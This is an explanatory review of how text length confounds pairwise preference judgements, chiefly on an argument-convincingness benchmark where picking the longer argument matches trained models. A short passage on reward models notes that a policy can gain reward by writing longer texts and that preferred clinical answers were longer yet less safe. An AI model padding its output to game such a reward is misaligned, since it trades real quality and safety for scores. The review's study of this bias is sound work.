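# Text length as a confound in preference judgements

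## What is a preference judgement, and what does a length baseline test?

Potash, Bhattacharya and Rumshisky (2017), in *Length, Interchangeability, and External Knowledge*, found that picking the longer of two arguments by character count predicted people's choices about as well as trained models that read the arguments. On a benchmark of short arguments from debate websites, this rule picked the argument people preferred 77.3% of the time, compared with 78.1% and 75.7% for the two models published with the benchmark.

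A preference judgement is a labeller's choice of the better of two texts. The labeller may be a crowd worker, an expert or a chatbot user. Researchers collect these judgements to test software that assesses writing, and AI developers collect them to compare and train language models. People tend to choose the longer text. This link between a text's length and its chance of winning is called the length cue. It makes the judgements hard to interpret, because a longer text may win because it is better or just because it is longer.

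### Why judge in pairs?

Instead of choosing between two texts, a judge can score each one separately. In principle, scores carry more information. A mark out of 100 can take about a hundred values, while a choice between two texts yields a single bit, and comparing two marks also recovers the choice. In *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested whether this reasoning holds for human judges. They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, with 100 people per task. Each person either wrote down numbers or picked the larger of two items, and the researchers then converted the numbers into choices and counted the errors. Direct comparison produced fewer errors and took less time in all seven tasks. For distances between cities, the error rate was 17% with comparison and 46% with scoring. For counting spelling mistakes,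 the rates were closer, at 40% and 46%, but the median worker finished in 144 seconds with comparison and 525 with scoring.

Shah and colleagues explain this by arguing that people don't compare two things by first scoring each in their heads. Scores are also hard to calibrate, since some raters are generous and others strict, and the same rater's standards may drift over time. Choosing between two items avoids this problem because it doesn't use a scale. However, the advantage of choices over scores was smallest for advertising taglines, the task closest to judging prose (29% error for choices, 31% for scores). That task had no right answers, so "error" meant only that workers disagreed with each other. The case for paired choices therefore looks weaker for writing than for the task about cities.

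For arguments, the case for comparing pairs rests more on how odd it feels to score one argument alone. Habernal and Gurevych (2016), in *Which argument is more convincing?*, built the benchmark on which the length rule did so well, and they considered a single score for one argument "highly subjective". One of their pairs supports compulsory physical education. The first argument is misspelt and ends in four exclamation marks, but it cites a number of deaths and blames them on inactivity. The second asserts that some children, especially rich ones, understand nothing except physical education. It is hard to give the first argument a mark out of ten, but easy to see that it beats the second. Four of the five workers who saw the pair chose the first, and the fifth called it a tie. Both arguments in a pair always took the same side, so workers had less opportunity to vote for their own opinion.

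These workers judged convincingness, meaning which of two arguments persuades more. That differs from logical soundness, which requires true premises and a conclusion that follows from them, and the instructions told workers not to judge whether the proposition was true. Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, in *Argumentation Quality Assessment*, point out that few real-life arguments are sound in this sense, so theorists mostly ask for cogency instead, meaning acceptable premises that are relevant to the conclusion and sufficient to draw it. They compared the crowd's choices on 736 pairs with ratings that three experts had given to each argument separately. The rank correlation with convincingness, where 1 is perfect agreement, was .64 for overall quality, .59 for cogency and .38 for emotional appeal. So the crowd was responding to something that experts also recognise as quality, and not only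 to emotional appeal. But the experts read the same texts at the same lengths, so their agreement with the crowd can't rule out that both groups preferred longer arguments.

Comparing texts in pairs also has a drawback, because it can draw a judge's attention to any difference between them, relevant or not. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) measured this in AI judges, which are language models asked to say which of two texts is better. They took pairs on which a judge had already chosen, made the losing answer wordier, and asked again. Averaged over four judges, the preference flipped in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the two answers, and in about 9% when it scored each answer alone. Tripathi and colleagues acknowledge that a judge scoring each answer alone may miss subtle differences that matter. Their experiment also involved no human judges,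 so it doesn't show how often people's preferences would flip.

### Accuracy, chance and baselines

Accuracy is the share of pairs for which a method picks the text that the labellers preferred. Guessing gives about 50%. In the benchmark's main version, which leaves out ties, the first argument wins 5,872 pairs and the second wins 5,778, so always picking the first gives 50.4%. Habernal and Gurevych estimated from a pilot study that a decent worker agrees with the pooled labels 93.5% of the time. A score in the high seventies is therefore well above chance but well below their estimate for a decent worker.

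A baseline is a simple method that a more elaborate one has to outscore before its added complexity deserves credit. Habernal and Gurevych compared their models with a classifier that looked only at which words and short phrases occur. That classifier reached 65%, which makes their 78% look like progress towards assessing arguments. The length baseline predicts that the longer text will be preferred, so it needs no training and uses only the length of each text. It reached 77.3%, which makes the 78% look like much less progress.

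### What does a tie with the length baseline mean?

Matching the length baseline's accuracy doesn't show that a model has only learned to measure length. Suppose the model and the baseline each get 77 of 100 pairs right. They may fail on the same 23 pairs, so that their predictions are identical, or on entirely different pairs, so that they disagree on 46.

The model scores 78%, but a length baseline, which has no access to what the arguments say, scores nearly the same. The benchmark therefore can't show that the model uses the arguments' content, though the model may do so.

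Researchers have worked through the same problem in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. Models that saw only the hypothesis did far better than guessing, because the crowd workers who wrote the hypotheses had worded them in ways that hinted at the answer. The word "sleeping", for instance, often appeared in contradictions. Many people inferred that models given both sentences were relying on these hints and ignoring the premise.

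Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested that inference in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*. On a standard dataset, a language model trained on part of the input reached 70%, and one trained on all of it reached 91%. They then rewrote the premises of 300 examples by hand to change the correct answer, but left the hypotheses, including their traces, unchanged. A model that ignored premises could not have responded to this change. The full model gave the new correct answer in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of change, and in 42% for the sixth, where a neutral pair became an implication. Srikanth and Rudinger call strong partial-input baselines "agnostic warning signs" because they give reason to suspect that a full model ignores context but don't settle whether it does.

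This reassurance doesn't automatically apply to arguments. The full inference model beat the partial one by 21 points, which was already a sign that the premise mattered. But on the argument benchmark, the better of the two original models beat the length rule by less than one point.

The reassurance also does not hold for every inference model. Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated the test by swapping in a premise from an unrelated example and checking whether the prediction changed. Across ten datasets, some models relied on the partial cue, to a degree that depended mainly on the data. As the researchers gave the language model GPT-3 more worked examples, its predictions depended less on the full input even though its accuracy rose, so accuracy is evidently a poor substitute for directly testing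 what a model uses.

A failed baseline also proves little. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built artificial datasets with trivial patterns that no partial-input model could detect, then found such patterns in a real dataset. A hypothesis-only model that was also given a few simple patterns from the premise solved 15% of the examples previously considered hard. Even if the length rule had scored 50% on the argument benchmark, some other shortcut might still have worked.

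### Length as a confound

A confound is a variable related to both the quality being studied and the label, so its effect can be mistaken for the effect of that quality. Here are two invented arguments for opening a town library on Sundays.

> **Argument A.** The library should open on the days when most members can come. Most members can come on Sundays, so it should open then.
>
> **Argument B.** Sunday opening is a great idea and the town really needs it. Everybody wants the library open on Sundays, because Sunday opening would be great for the town. It would be great for families, great for students and great for everybody else, and that is why the library really should be open on Sundays.

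Argument A is valid, and it is sound if its premises are true. Argument B is more than twice as long and is mostly padding. If a labeller picks B, something other than the reasoning decided the choice, plausibly B's length or its enthusiasm. Most pairs don't separate length from quality this clearly. Potash and colleagues note that arguments tend to convince when they provide more facts and more depth. Those take words, so the longer argument is often also the better one, and a label in its favour fits both explanations equally well. On a benchmark made up mostly of such pairs, a good judge of arguments and a character count would get the same high score.

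The usual way of turning preference judgements into scores makes the confounding easy to see. The Bradley–Terry model gives each text a score s and sets the chance that one text beats another by the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The sigmoid, or logistic, function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 0.5, a lead of 1 gives 0.73 and a lead of 2 gives 0.88. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change these values.

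According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023), Ernst Zermelo first described the model in 1928, for chess, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952. Its older form gives each item a positive strength π and sets the chance that A beats B at π_A / (π_A + π_B). Writing each π as e^s and dividing top and bottom by e^(s_A) gives the sigmoid version. The model therefore implies that odds multiply along a chain. If A beats B at 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A must beat C at 6 to 1.

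This assumes that texts can be ranked on a single scale, but people's choices may not fit one. Habernal and Gurevych looked for cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. After setting aside ties and unreliable labels, they had to drop about 35 of roughly 400 pairs per topic to remove the cycles. A single ranking therefore fits most of the choices, but the benchmark's main version is more consistent than the raw judgements because it excludes those pairs.

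Now suppose the concise library argument, A, leads B by 1 in quality. If labellers judged on quality alone, A would win 73% of the time. But if each extra word also adds 0.05 to an argument's appeal (a figure invented for this example), B's 31 extra words add 1.55. A's lead of 1 becomes a deficit of 0.55, and A wins only 37% of the time. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the resulting labels will put B ahead, and the fitted scores alone won't show that length is the reason.

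The same formula underlies reward models, which are trained on preference judgements to score texts. In the definition given by *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing* (2026), a higher score means that labellers are more likely to prefer the text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard recipe, which adjusts the model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible under Bradley–Terry. Developers then train another language model, the policy, to write texts that score highly. If the labels favour longer texts, the policy can earn more reward by writing longer ones.

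In pairwise comparisons of responses to clinical cases, *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the winning responses were systematically longer than the losing ones. Higher Bradley–Terry preference was also associated with lower ratings on safety-critical criteria, whether the case descriptions were short or long. A reward model fitted to labels like these would tend to favour responses that are longer and worse on those criteria.

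## How well does choosing the longer argument do?

The 77.3% figure comes from a single dataset, UKPConvArg1. Habernal and Gurevych built it from arguments on two debate websites, CreateDebate and ProCon, whose licences allowed them to republish the text. They kept debates with at least 25 direct answers of 10 to 110 words, a range wide enough for length to matter, and removed silly debates such as Superman against Batman. This left 16 debates, on questions such as school uniforms, gay marriage and whether Firefox is better than Internet Explorer. Splitting each debate by side gave 32 topics.

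They drew 25 to 35 arguments at random from each topic and paired each one with every other. A topic with 30 arguments yields 435 pairs, and the 32 topics together yielded 16,927. The procedure did not match arguments by length, so a 12-word assertion could be paired with a 100-word paragraph containing several reasons. The upper limit on length did remove the longest posts. Before that, the mean length was 66 words but the median was only 36, because a few posts were very long.

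### From 16,927 pairs to 11,650

Five workers judged each pair and could call it a tie. About 3,900 people took part, at a total cost of $5,520. Habernal and Gurevych combined the five votes into one label using MACE, a statistical model that estimates how reliable each worker is and weights their votes accordingly. They dropped the 5% of pairs with the least certain labels, which left 16,081. For the benchmark's main version, they also dropped 3,289 ties and then 1,142 pairs that contradicted a consistent ordering of the arguments, which left 11,650.

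The contradictory pairs were the ones that would have closed a cycle. Breaking a cycle means dropping one of its pairs, so Habernal and Gurevych needed a way to decide which. They gave each pair a weight:

w = σ(S − 10 × D)

Here S is the total reliability of the workers who agreed with the label, D is the total for those who disagreed, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. If all five workers have a reliability of 0.8, a unanimous pair gets a weight of σ(4) = 0.98, but a four-to-one pair gets σ(3.2 − 8) = 0.008. Pairs were then added to the order from the highest weight down, and any that closed a cycle were discarded. So the discarded pairs tended to be ones on which workers had disagreed.

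This cleaning especially helps a rule that always names a winner, because such a rule gets every tie wrong and ties made up a fifth of the 16,081 labelled pairs. If ties count as misses, the length baseline is right on between 56% and 63% of all the labelled pairs, depending on how it does on the 1,142 contradictory ones. The 77.3% figure is fair for comparing methods on the same cleaned pairs, but it is a poor estimate of how often people prefer the longer argument when they can say that neither is better.

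### Picking the winner of a pair

Habernal and Gurevych trained each model on 31 topics and tested it on the remaining one, repeated this for every topic, and averaged the 32 accuracies. The test is demanding because a model never sees the test arguments during training. The length baseline needs no training, so the choice of training topics can't affect its accuracy.

The table gives the main results. The rows for length, the Siamese BLSTM and the summed embeddings are from Potash and colleagues, and the rest are from Habernal and Gurevych.

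| Method | How it chooses | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Good human worker | The most reliable worker on each pair, in a pilot study | 93.5% |
| Summed word embeddings | Represents each word as a list of numbers and adds the lists up, ignoring word order | 82.5% |
| Feature-rich SVM (support vector machine) | A classifier that uses about 64,000 features, including word pairs, grammar, sentiment and readability formulas | 78.1% |
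| **Length baseline** | Picks the argument with more characters | **77.3%** |
| BLSTM (bidirectional long short-term memory network) | A neural network that processes both arguments as one sequence of words, forwards and backwards | 75.7% |
| Siamese BLSTM | The same kind of network, but it processes each argument separately before comparing them | 74.2% |
| Word n-grams | An SVM that uses only which words and short phrases occur | 65% |

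Choosing the longer argument beats the n-grams by 12 points, the Siamese BLSTM by 3.1 and the original BLSTM by 1.6. It also does slightly better than a small neural network by Chalaguine and Schulz, which Potash and colleagues list at 76.6%.

Choosing the longer argument scores 0.8 points below the SVM, a difference of roughly 90 pairs out of 11,650. Potash and colleagues don't test whether that gap could be due to chance. Habernal and Gurevych tested the larger gap of 2.4 points between the SVM and the BLSTM, and it was only just significant (p = .041). It seems reasonable to treat choosing the longer argument and the SVM as performing equally well.

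Length clearly loses to the summed embeddings, by 5.2 points or about 600 pairs. This is a strange model to come out on top, since it can't distinguish "the state should control the press" from "the press should control the state". Both sentences contain the same words, so their sums are identical. Potash and colleagues concluded that the best method then available treated words as interchangeable, and that models of word order had yet to earn their keep on this task. (A sum also tends to grow as an argument gets longer, so this model isn't blind to length either.)

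They also tried to measure factual support directly, by scoring each argument on its similarity to Wikipedia articles. With no training, and using embeddings to represent the words, this reached 76.3% with 30 articles picked to match the debates and 76.4% with about 38,000 random articles. If the score had reflected support for an argument's facts, the relevant articles should have done better. Giving trained models access to Wikipedia didn't help much either. The best of these scored 82.1%, slightly below the summed embeddings on their own.

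Accuracy varied widely between topics for all of these methods. The SVM scored 90% on arguments for banning plastic water bottles and 66% on arguments for evolution. The summed embeddings ranged from 70% to 93%.

The human figure at the top of the table is a generous upper bound. For each pair in the pilot, Habernal and Gurevych took the worker whom MACE rated most reliable among those who had judged it, and compared that worker's choice with the pooled label. The worker's own vote had helped determine that label, which guaranteed some of the agreement. The figure also comes from the pilot rather than the final set of 11,650 pairs. There is certainly room for improvement above 77%, but how much is uncertain.

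### Ranking all the arguments on a topic

The benchmark's second task is to score each of the 1,052 arguments so that the arguments on each topic can be ranked by convincingness. Habernal and Gurevych derived the target scores with PageRank, the algorithm that Google first used to rank web pages. It gives an item a high score when many links point to it, especially links from other high-scoring items. They drew each link from the winner of a pair to the loser, so a high score means that an argument is *less* convincing.

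This direction probably explains why Potash and colleagues used 1/length instead of length for this task, although they don't give a reason. Short arguments tend to lose, which gives them a high PageRank score, so the score correlates positively with 1/length and would correlate negatively with length.

Potash and colleagues hadn't set out to test length at all. They began with metric entropy, a measure that they had earlier used on deleted tweets, on the idea that random-looking text is likely to be spam:

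metric entropy = H / length, where H = −Σ P(c) log₂ P(c)

P(c) is the share of the text's characters that are the character c, so H is high when a text uses many different characters about equally often. Metric entropy, which is H divided by length, had a correlation of .358 with the target scores. H alone reached only .097. That low result prompted a test of 1/length alone, which reached .353, so almost all of the measure's success came from dividing by length. The same was true for picking winners, where metric entropy scored 77.2% and length 77.3%.

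Those correlations are Pearson correlations, which measure how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. Spearman correlations compare only the order. Gleize, Shnarch and colleagues (2019), in *Are You Convinced?*, tested length on the same ranking task and got very different figures:

| Method | Pearson, all topics pooled | Spearman, all topics pooled | Pearson, averaged over topics | Spearman, averaged over topics |
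| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | .353 | .425 | .33 | .62 |
| SVM | .351 | .402 | .37 | .48 |
| BLSTM | .270 | .354 | .36 | .43 |

Habernal and Gurevych put the arguments from all 32 topics into one list and computed a single correlation, and Potash and colleagues compared length with those results. Gleize and colleagues instead followed a later paper by Simpson and Gurevych (2018), which computed a correlation for each topic and averaged the 32 results. The two procedures measure different things, so their figures can't be compared directly.

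The average correlation within topics can be very different from the correlation across all arguments pooled together. In an invented example, one topic has arguments of 20, 30 and 40 words, and another has arguments of 70, 80 and 90 words. In both topics, the shortest argument has a convincingness score of 1, the middle one 2 and the longest 3. Length ranks the arguments within each topic perfectly, so the average Spearman correlation is 1. Pooling the six arguments lowers the correlation to 0.48, because the worst argument in the second topic is longer than the best argument in the first.

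Pooling these scores across topics is questionable. Habernal and Gurevych ranked each topic separately, so a score reflects how an argument compared with others on the same topic. The workers never compared an argument about spanking with one about web browsers. Averaging the per-topic results relies only on comparisons the workers made.

The Pearson figures for length also differ because Gleize and colleagues used length, while Potash and colleagues used 1/length. Switching between the two reverses the order of the arguments, which changes only the sign of a Spearman correlation. A Pearson correlation can also change in size, because it depends on the gaps between values. Going from 10 words to 20 halves 1/length, while going from 100 to 110 hardly changes it.

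The comparison is fair within each column. When all topics are pooled, length in characters ties with the SVM on Pearson and is slightly ahead on Spearman. When the results are averaged over topics, length loses to both trained models on Pearson but beats both by a wide margin on Spearman. Length is good at ordering a topic's arguments but worse at predicting how far apart their scores are. The order matters more to someone who wants the best arguments at the top of a list.

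### Did later models pull ahead?

Choosing the longer argument picks the winner 77% of the time, and some methods do better. Gleize and colleagues list two methods from Simpson and Gurevych at 80% and 81%. Both use Gaussian processes, a statistical technique that predicts an argument's score from the scores of similar arguments. A neural network by Gleize and colleagues also reached 81%. It scores each argument by itself, which the original SVM and BLSTM couldn't do after training on pairs, and uses the Bradley–Terry formula to convert two scores into the probability that one argument beats the other.

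In *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment*, Toledo, Gretz and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, Google's pretrained language model, further on the argument pairs, and it reached 83% accuracy. Choosing the longer argument reached 76%, with length measured in tokens (roughly, words and punctuation marks) instead of characters. They also report AUC, which measures how well a method's scores separate the pairs that the first argument won from those that the second won. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. BERT scored 0.89 and length 0.78, so BERT's advantage also holds when the measure accounts for how strongly each method favours one argument.

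Two details make this progress look slower. Toledo and colleagues quote the 80% and 81% for the Gaussian-process methods but couldn't reproduce them. Neither they nor Gleize and colleagues include the summed embeddings in their comparisons. That 2017 model ignores word order and scored 82.5%, about half a point below BERT.

Length stayed competitive for longer on ranking. Toledo and colleagues' BERT-based ranking model had a Spearman correlation of .59 on this benchmark, slightly below the .62 that Gleize and colleagues found for length. The two papers average over topics in slightly different ways, so the gap may not mean much, but BERT clearly did not do much better than length on this measure. Its Pearson correlation was much higher, at .49 against .33 for length. The methods that beat length on both measures were one of the Gaussian-process methods (.44 Pearson and .67 Spearman) and the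 network from Gleize and colleagues (.47 and .67).

### Language models on the same pairs

*Persuasion Index* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest score here. It tested GPT-4o, a language model, by asking which of two arguments was more persuasive. With no examples or further training, GPT-4o agreed with the labels 85.5% of the time. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, so this figure doesn't measure what models can do in late 2026.

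GPT-4o's 85.5% also isn't directly comparable with BERT's 83%. Gong and colleagues split the pairs at random instead of holding out whole topics, so an argument in a test pair could also appear in training pairs. That can't have helped GPT-4o, which they didn't train, but it may have helped the other models in their comparison. The test set was also small. They report a dataset of 11,650 pairs, but their regression used 1,600 training pairs, which implies about 400 test pairs at their 80/20 split. With 400 pairs, chance can move GPT-4o's score by about 3.5 points either way, enough to cover the gap to BERT. The labels have also been public since 2016, so GPT-4o's training data may have included them.

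Gong and colleagues also trained RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT, ten times with different random seeds. Its average accuracy was 69.7%, well below that of choosing the longer argument on the full benchmark. Four runs scored between 52% and 59%, little better than guessing in most cases, while the other six scored between 77% and 85%. Gong and colleagues used only two passes through the training data and didn't tune the settings, so the low average probably reflects unstable training more than any limit of the model. The spread is also a reason not to trust a single training run, which could have put RoBERTa either far below length or well above it.

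Gong and colleagues were mainly interested in a simpler model with 55 features of persuasive language, such as causal connectives, statistics, and words that express fear or anger. One feature is the argument's length. The model scored 77.5%, almost exactly what length alone scores on the full benchmark. They don't report a length baseline on their own test pairs, so it isn't clear how much the other 54 features add. When they removed each feature in turn and retrained the model, removing length reduced performance most, lowering the AUC from .858 to .830 and the accuracy from 77.5% to 76%. The model can therefore do well without an explicit length feature, but longer arguments have more chances to contain a statistic or a connective, so the remaining features may carry some of the same information.

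Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026), in *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, tested more models, but on a different dataset. Webis-ArgQuality-20 has 1,271 arguments on 20 topics and 13,952 comparisons, each judged for logical, rhetorical and dialectical quality (how far an argument helps to resolve a disagreement). They asked 12 openly available language models to pick the better argument in a pair or declare a tie. They then used a Bradley–Terry model to rank the arguments from these choices, and compared the ranking with one based on human choices. The best language model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, matched the human label on 53% of pairs, and its ranking had a Spearman correlation of .48 with the human one.

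The 53% is not directly comparable with 83% or 85.5%, because these models had three options instead of two, and the dataset's creators had neither removed ties nor collected more than one judgement per pair. Random choice matched the human label 36% of the time, and always giving the most common answer matched it about 47% of the time. Ocampo and colleagues use only these two baselines. On UKPConvArg1, always giving the most common answer scores 50% and length scores 77%, so a model can comfortably beat the most common answer and still do no better than length. Llama's six-point lead over the most common answer therefore doesn't show whether it would also beat a character count on the three-option dataset.

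Neither of these 2026 papers reports a length baseline, although Gleize et al. (2019) and Toledo et al. (2019) both did. Two omissions are too few to establish a trend, but they show that researchers still publish argument-quality scores without this check.

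## Why did trained models do no better than a character count?

The trained models could use length without being given a character count, because most ways of turning a text into numbers also encode its length. The SVM is the clearest case. Habernal and Gurevych don't list total length among its features, but they do list counts of long words and of several types of named entity (people, places and so on), and the presence or absence of each word, word pair and grammatical construction. A 100-word argument almost always contains more distinct words than a 12-word one, and usually more names. Other features are ratios, such as the ratio of exclamation marks, which don't rise directly with length.

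### Adding up word vectors

Summed embeddings reflect length because each word adds another vector (a list of 300 numbers) to the argument's total. These totals could get large enough to disrupt training, so Potash and colleagues divided each one by 100. This shrinks long and short arguments by the same factor, so the longer ones still tend to have bigger numbers. Dividing by the number of words instead would have given an average and removed most of the effect of length.

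Here is an invented example with only two numbers per word: "uniforms" is (3, 1), "save" is (1, 2) and "money" is (2, 0).

| Text | Sum divided by 100 | Average |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniforms save money. | (0.06, 0.03) | (2, 1) |
| Uniforms save money. Uniforms save money. | (0.12, 0.06) | (2, 1) |

The second text adds only padding. Suppose a model multiplies each number by 10 and adds the results. With the sums, the texts score 0.9 and 1.8, and the sigmoid of the difference gives the padded text a 71% chance of winning. With the averages, the texts get the same score, so each has a 50% chance.

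As Potash and colleagues write out their model, nothing nonlinear happens before the final sigmoid. Each word therefore adds a fixed number of points to its argument's score, wherever it appears:

score = p(word 1) + p(word 2) + … + p(word n)

The model amounts to a weighted word count. Training can make some words worth more points than others, or give some words negative values. If every word were worth the same positive number of points, the model would be a plain word count.

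Averaging word vectors doesn't completely remove information about a text's length. In *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016) trained classifiers to tell which of eight length ranges a Wikipedia sentence fell into, using only a vector that represented the sentence. Always guessing the most common range was right 20% of the time, while classifiers given averaged word vectors were right 45% to 65% of the time. The researchers attributed this to word vectors pointing in different directions and partly cancelling out, so that an average over many words lies closer to zero than an average over a few. Replacing every word with a random one lowered the accuracy only slightly, so the result didn't depend much on long sentences using particular words.

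Adi and colleagues also tested vectors from LSTMs, the family of networks that includes the benchmark's BLSTM. With large enough vectors, the classifiers identified the length range 82% to 87% of the time. However, these LSTMs had been trained to reproduce whole sentences, which is hard without encoding their length. A network trained to pick winning arguments may not retain length as well.

Recent language models also represent length internally. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in text of fixed width. The model receives tokens without their character counts. Yet a linear formula applied to its internal activations after the first layer could recover the number of characters since the last line break almost exactly (R² = 0.985, where 1 is perfect). When the researchers replaced the internal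 count with a different one, the model's line-break predictions changed accordingly, so it was using the count.

Other work finds similar signals for the length of a model's own answers. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) predicted the length of an answer from the model's internal state before the model had written anything. On ordinary-language datasets, the error was 57% to 88% of that from always guessing the median. *Length Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) traced such information to particular units in an early layer, and scaling those units changed how much the model wrote. None of these experiments involved a model judging between two texts. They make it plausible that a language model used as a judge has information about length, but they don't measure how much its verdicts depend on it.

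### Why training picks up length

In each round of testing, the models trained on about 11,300 pairs, but those pairs were combinations of only about 1,020 different arguments. A thousand short posts is plenty for learning that longer posts tend to win, but not much for learning to recognise a good reason on any topic.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity (how reliably it indicates the label) from its availability (how easily a model can extract it). They built artificial datasets in which one feature indicated the correct label 90% of the time and another 85%, then made the less predictive feature 64 times larger in the input. Neural networks relied on that feature more than an optimal classifier would, and this bias was stronger in deeper networks. Linear models showed little of it. Repeating a feature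 also makes it more available, and the SVM's input repeats length in many forms, such as the counts of names and long words.

The argument benchmark differs somewhat from the case Hermann and colleagues studied, because length wasn't clearly the weaker feature. Length predicted the labels 77% of the time, and most of the early trained models did no better. A bias towards easy features could have added to the models' reliance on length, but ordinary learning from the labels is enough to explain it. A model that learns to predict these labels should use length to some extent, which is why Hermann and colleagues count only reliance beyond the optimal amount as bias.

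The design of the test also favours length. Every test topic was new to the model, so what it had learned about topic words was mostly useless, while longer arguments still tended to win. "Obese", for example, may be a useful word when the topic is physical education, but it doesn't help when comparing web browsers. This fits the poor result of the classifier that used only words and short phrases, which scored 65%. That result is still a little odd, since a longer argument contains more distinct words and the classifier could in principle have counted them. Perhaps length was too hard to extract when it was spread over thousands of separate features.

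Simpson and Gurevych (2018), in *Finding Convincing Arguments Using Scalable Bayesian Preference Learning*, examined which features most influenced one of their Gaussian-process models. These included several measures of sentiment and the share of words with more than six letters. Only three word n-grams stood out, and two of them were "to" and "in". They suggest that most n-grams relate to convincingness only within particular topics, so a model trained on 31 other topics can't make much use of them. "To" and "in" occur in debates about any topic, and a longer text is more likely to contain them. The researchers stopped the tuning after 25 steps to save time, so the analysis may have missed some useful features.

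Some evidence suggests that models behave differently on familiar topics. *Cross-topic Argument Mining from Heterogeneous Sources Using Attention-based Neural Networks* (2018) covers a related task, finding arguments in text. When the training data included examples from the test topic, the models tended to emphasise topic-related information over features that apply to any topic. Models might therefore have relied less on length in a convincingness benchmark with familiar test topics, although this experiment didn't involve judging convincingness.

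Chalaguine and Schulz (2017) tested features more directly by training a small neural network on a limited set of them and measuring how well individual types performed. Length was a strong predictor, and their best network came within two points of the SVM, which used 64,000 features. Potash and colleagues object that training obscures how much a feature predicts by itself, because the result also depends on how the network uses it. The length baseline avoids this problem because it involves no training.

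### The .96 correlation between length and the SVM

Potash and colleagues calculated each method's accuracy on each of the 32 topics, and then correlated these accuracies between methods. The correlations with length were:

| Method | Correlation with length across topics |
| --- | --- |
| SVM | .964 |
| Untrained similarity to Wikipedia, using embeddings | .915 |
| Summed embeddings | .647 |
| BLSTM | .508 |
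| Siamese BLSTM | .202 |

They conclude that the SVM's main predictive power "can be distilled into using the text length". This is stronger than the evidence allows. The correlation shows that the SVM and length did well and badly on the same topics, but it doesn't compare their choices on individual pairs. Given their overall accuracies, the two methods could have made the same choice on anywhere from 55% to 99% of pairs.

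One alternative explanation is that some topics are hard for every method. Habernal and Gurevych noticed, for example, that both of their models struggled with arguments that a lousy father is better than none. But if shared difficulty were the whole explanation, the BLSTM should also follow length closely, and its correlation is only .508. The other correlations above .9 are mostly between methods that share a component, such as the summed embeddings and two trained Wikipedia models that also sum embeddings (.948 and .969). So the SVM probably relied heavily on length. A count of how often it chose the longer argument would test this directly, but Potash and colleagues don't report one.

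The two BLSTMs seem to have fallen short for a different reason. With only 32 topics, a correlation of .202 is compatible with no relationship, and the Siamese BLSTM scored three points below the length rule. If it had simply learned that rule, its accuracy should have been about 77% and should have risen and fallen with the rule's from topic to topic. It probably relied more on other cues that worked less well. Habernal and Gurevych examined about fifty errors and found a few pairs on which the original BLSTM had correctly handled jokes or off-topic arguments and the SVM had not. The SVM was better at marking down arguments written in capitals.

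The .915 correlation between Wikipedia similarity and length puzzled Potash and colleagues, since the method was meant to measure factual support. They suggest that longer Wikipedia articles produce larger vectors and so larger scores. But they point out that this should also apply to a version that uses word counts instead of embeddings, and that version correlates with length at only .530.

Another possible answer is that the formula roughly measures an argument's length. Both arguments in a pair are compared with the same articles, so the articles' length can't favour either one. Let W be the sum of all the article vectors. An argument's score is then the sum of its words' similarities to W. If most words are somewhat similar to W, this is close to a word count, almost regardless of which articles go into W. That would explain why random articles worked as well as relevant ones. In the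 version with word counts, each word adds the number of times it occurs in the articles. "The" then adds far more than "uniform", so the score mostly reflects how many very common words the argument contains, which is a much rougher measure of length.

### Errors by labellers' reason

Gleize and colleagues used the workers' explanations to find out where a trained network does better than the length baseline. The workers had to write a short reason for every choice, and Habernal and Gurevych later sorted these reasons into categories. Gleize and colleagues took the pairs whose reasons all fell into one category and compared their network's error rate with the baseline's.

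The network's largest improvements came where workers said that an argument was better thought out or better presented, or that its rival was off-topic or merely a rant. This makes sense, since a character count can't distinguish a long rant from a long argument. In three categories, length made fewer errors than the network:

- one argument gave more details, information or examples
- one argument lacked support or credibility
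- one argument was more balanced and covered several viewpoints

The first of these is by far the most common reason in the dataset. The network did worse than length on those pairs, which helps explain why its overall accuracy was only about four points higher. On pairs where the reason was balance, the network's error rate was 57% higher than length's. If length got 20 of every 100 such pairs wrong, the network would get about 31 wrong. Covering several viewpoints takes space, so length may be an unusually good guide there. These pairs make up only 3% of the dataset, and Gleize and colleagues suggest that the network may have needed more of them to learn from.

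The comparison is limited because it covers one network and leaves out pairs with mixed reasons. But it shows that the network and the length baseline fail on different kinds of pairs, so the network had learned something other than a noisy version of the length rule.

### What did the summed embeddings add?

The summed-embedding model scored 82.5%, getting about 600 more pairs right than the length baseline, so there is a signal in these arguments beyond length. The baseline always picks the longer argument, so the model must have correctly picked the shorter one at least that many times. That is at least 23% of the roughly 2,640 pairs the baseline got wrong.

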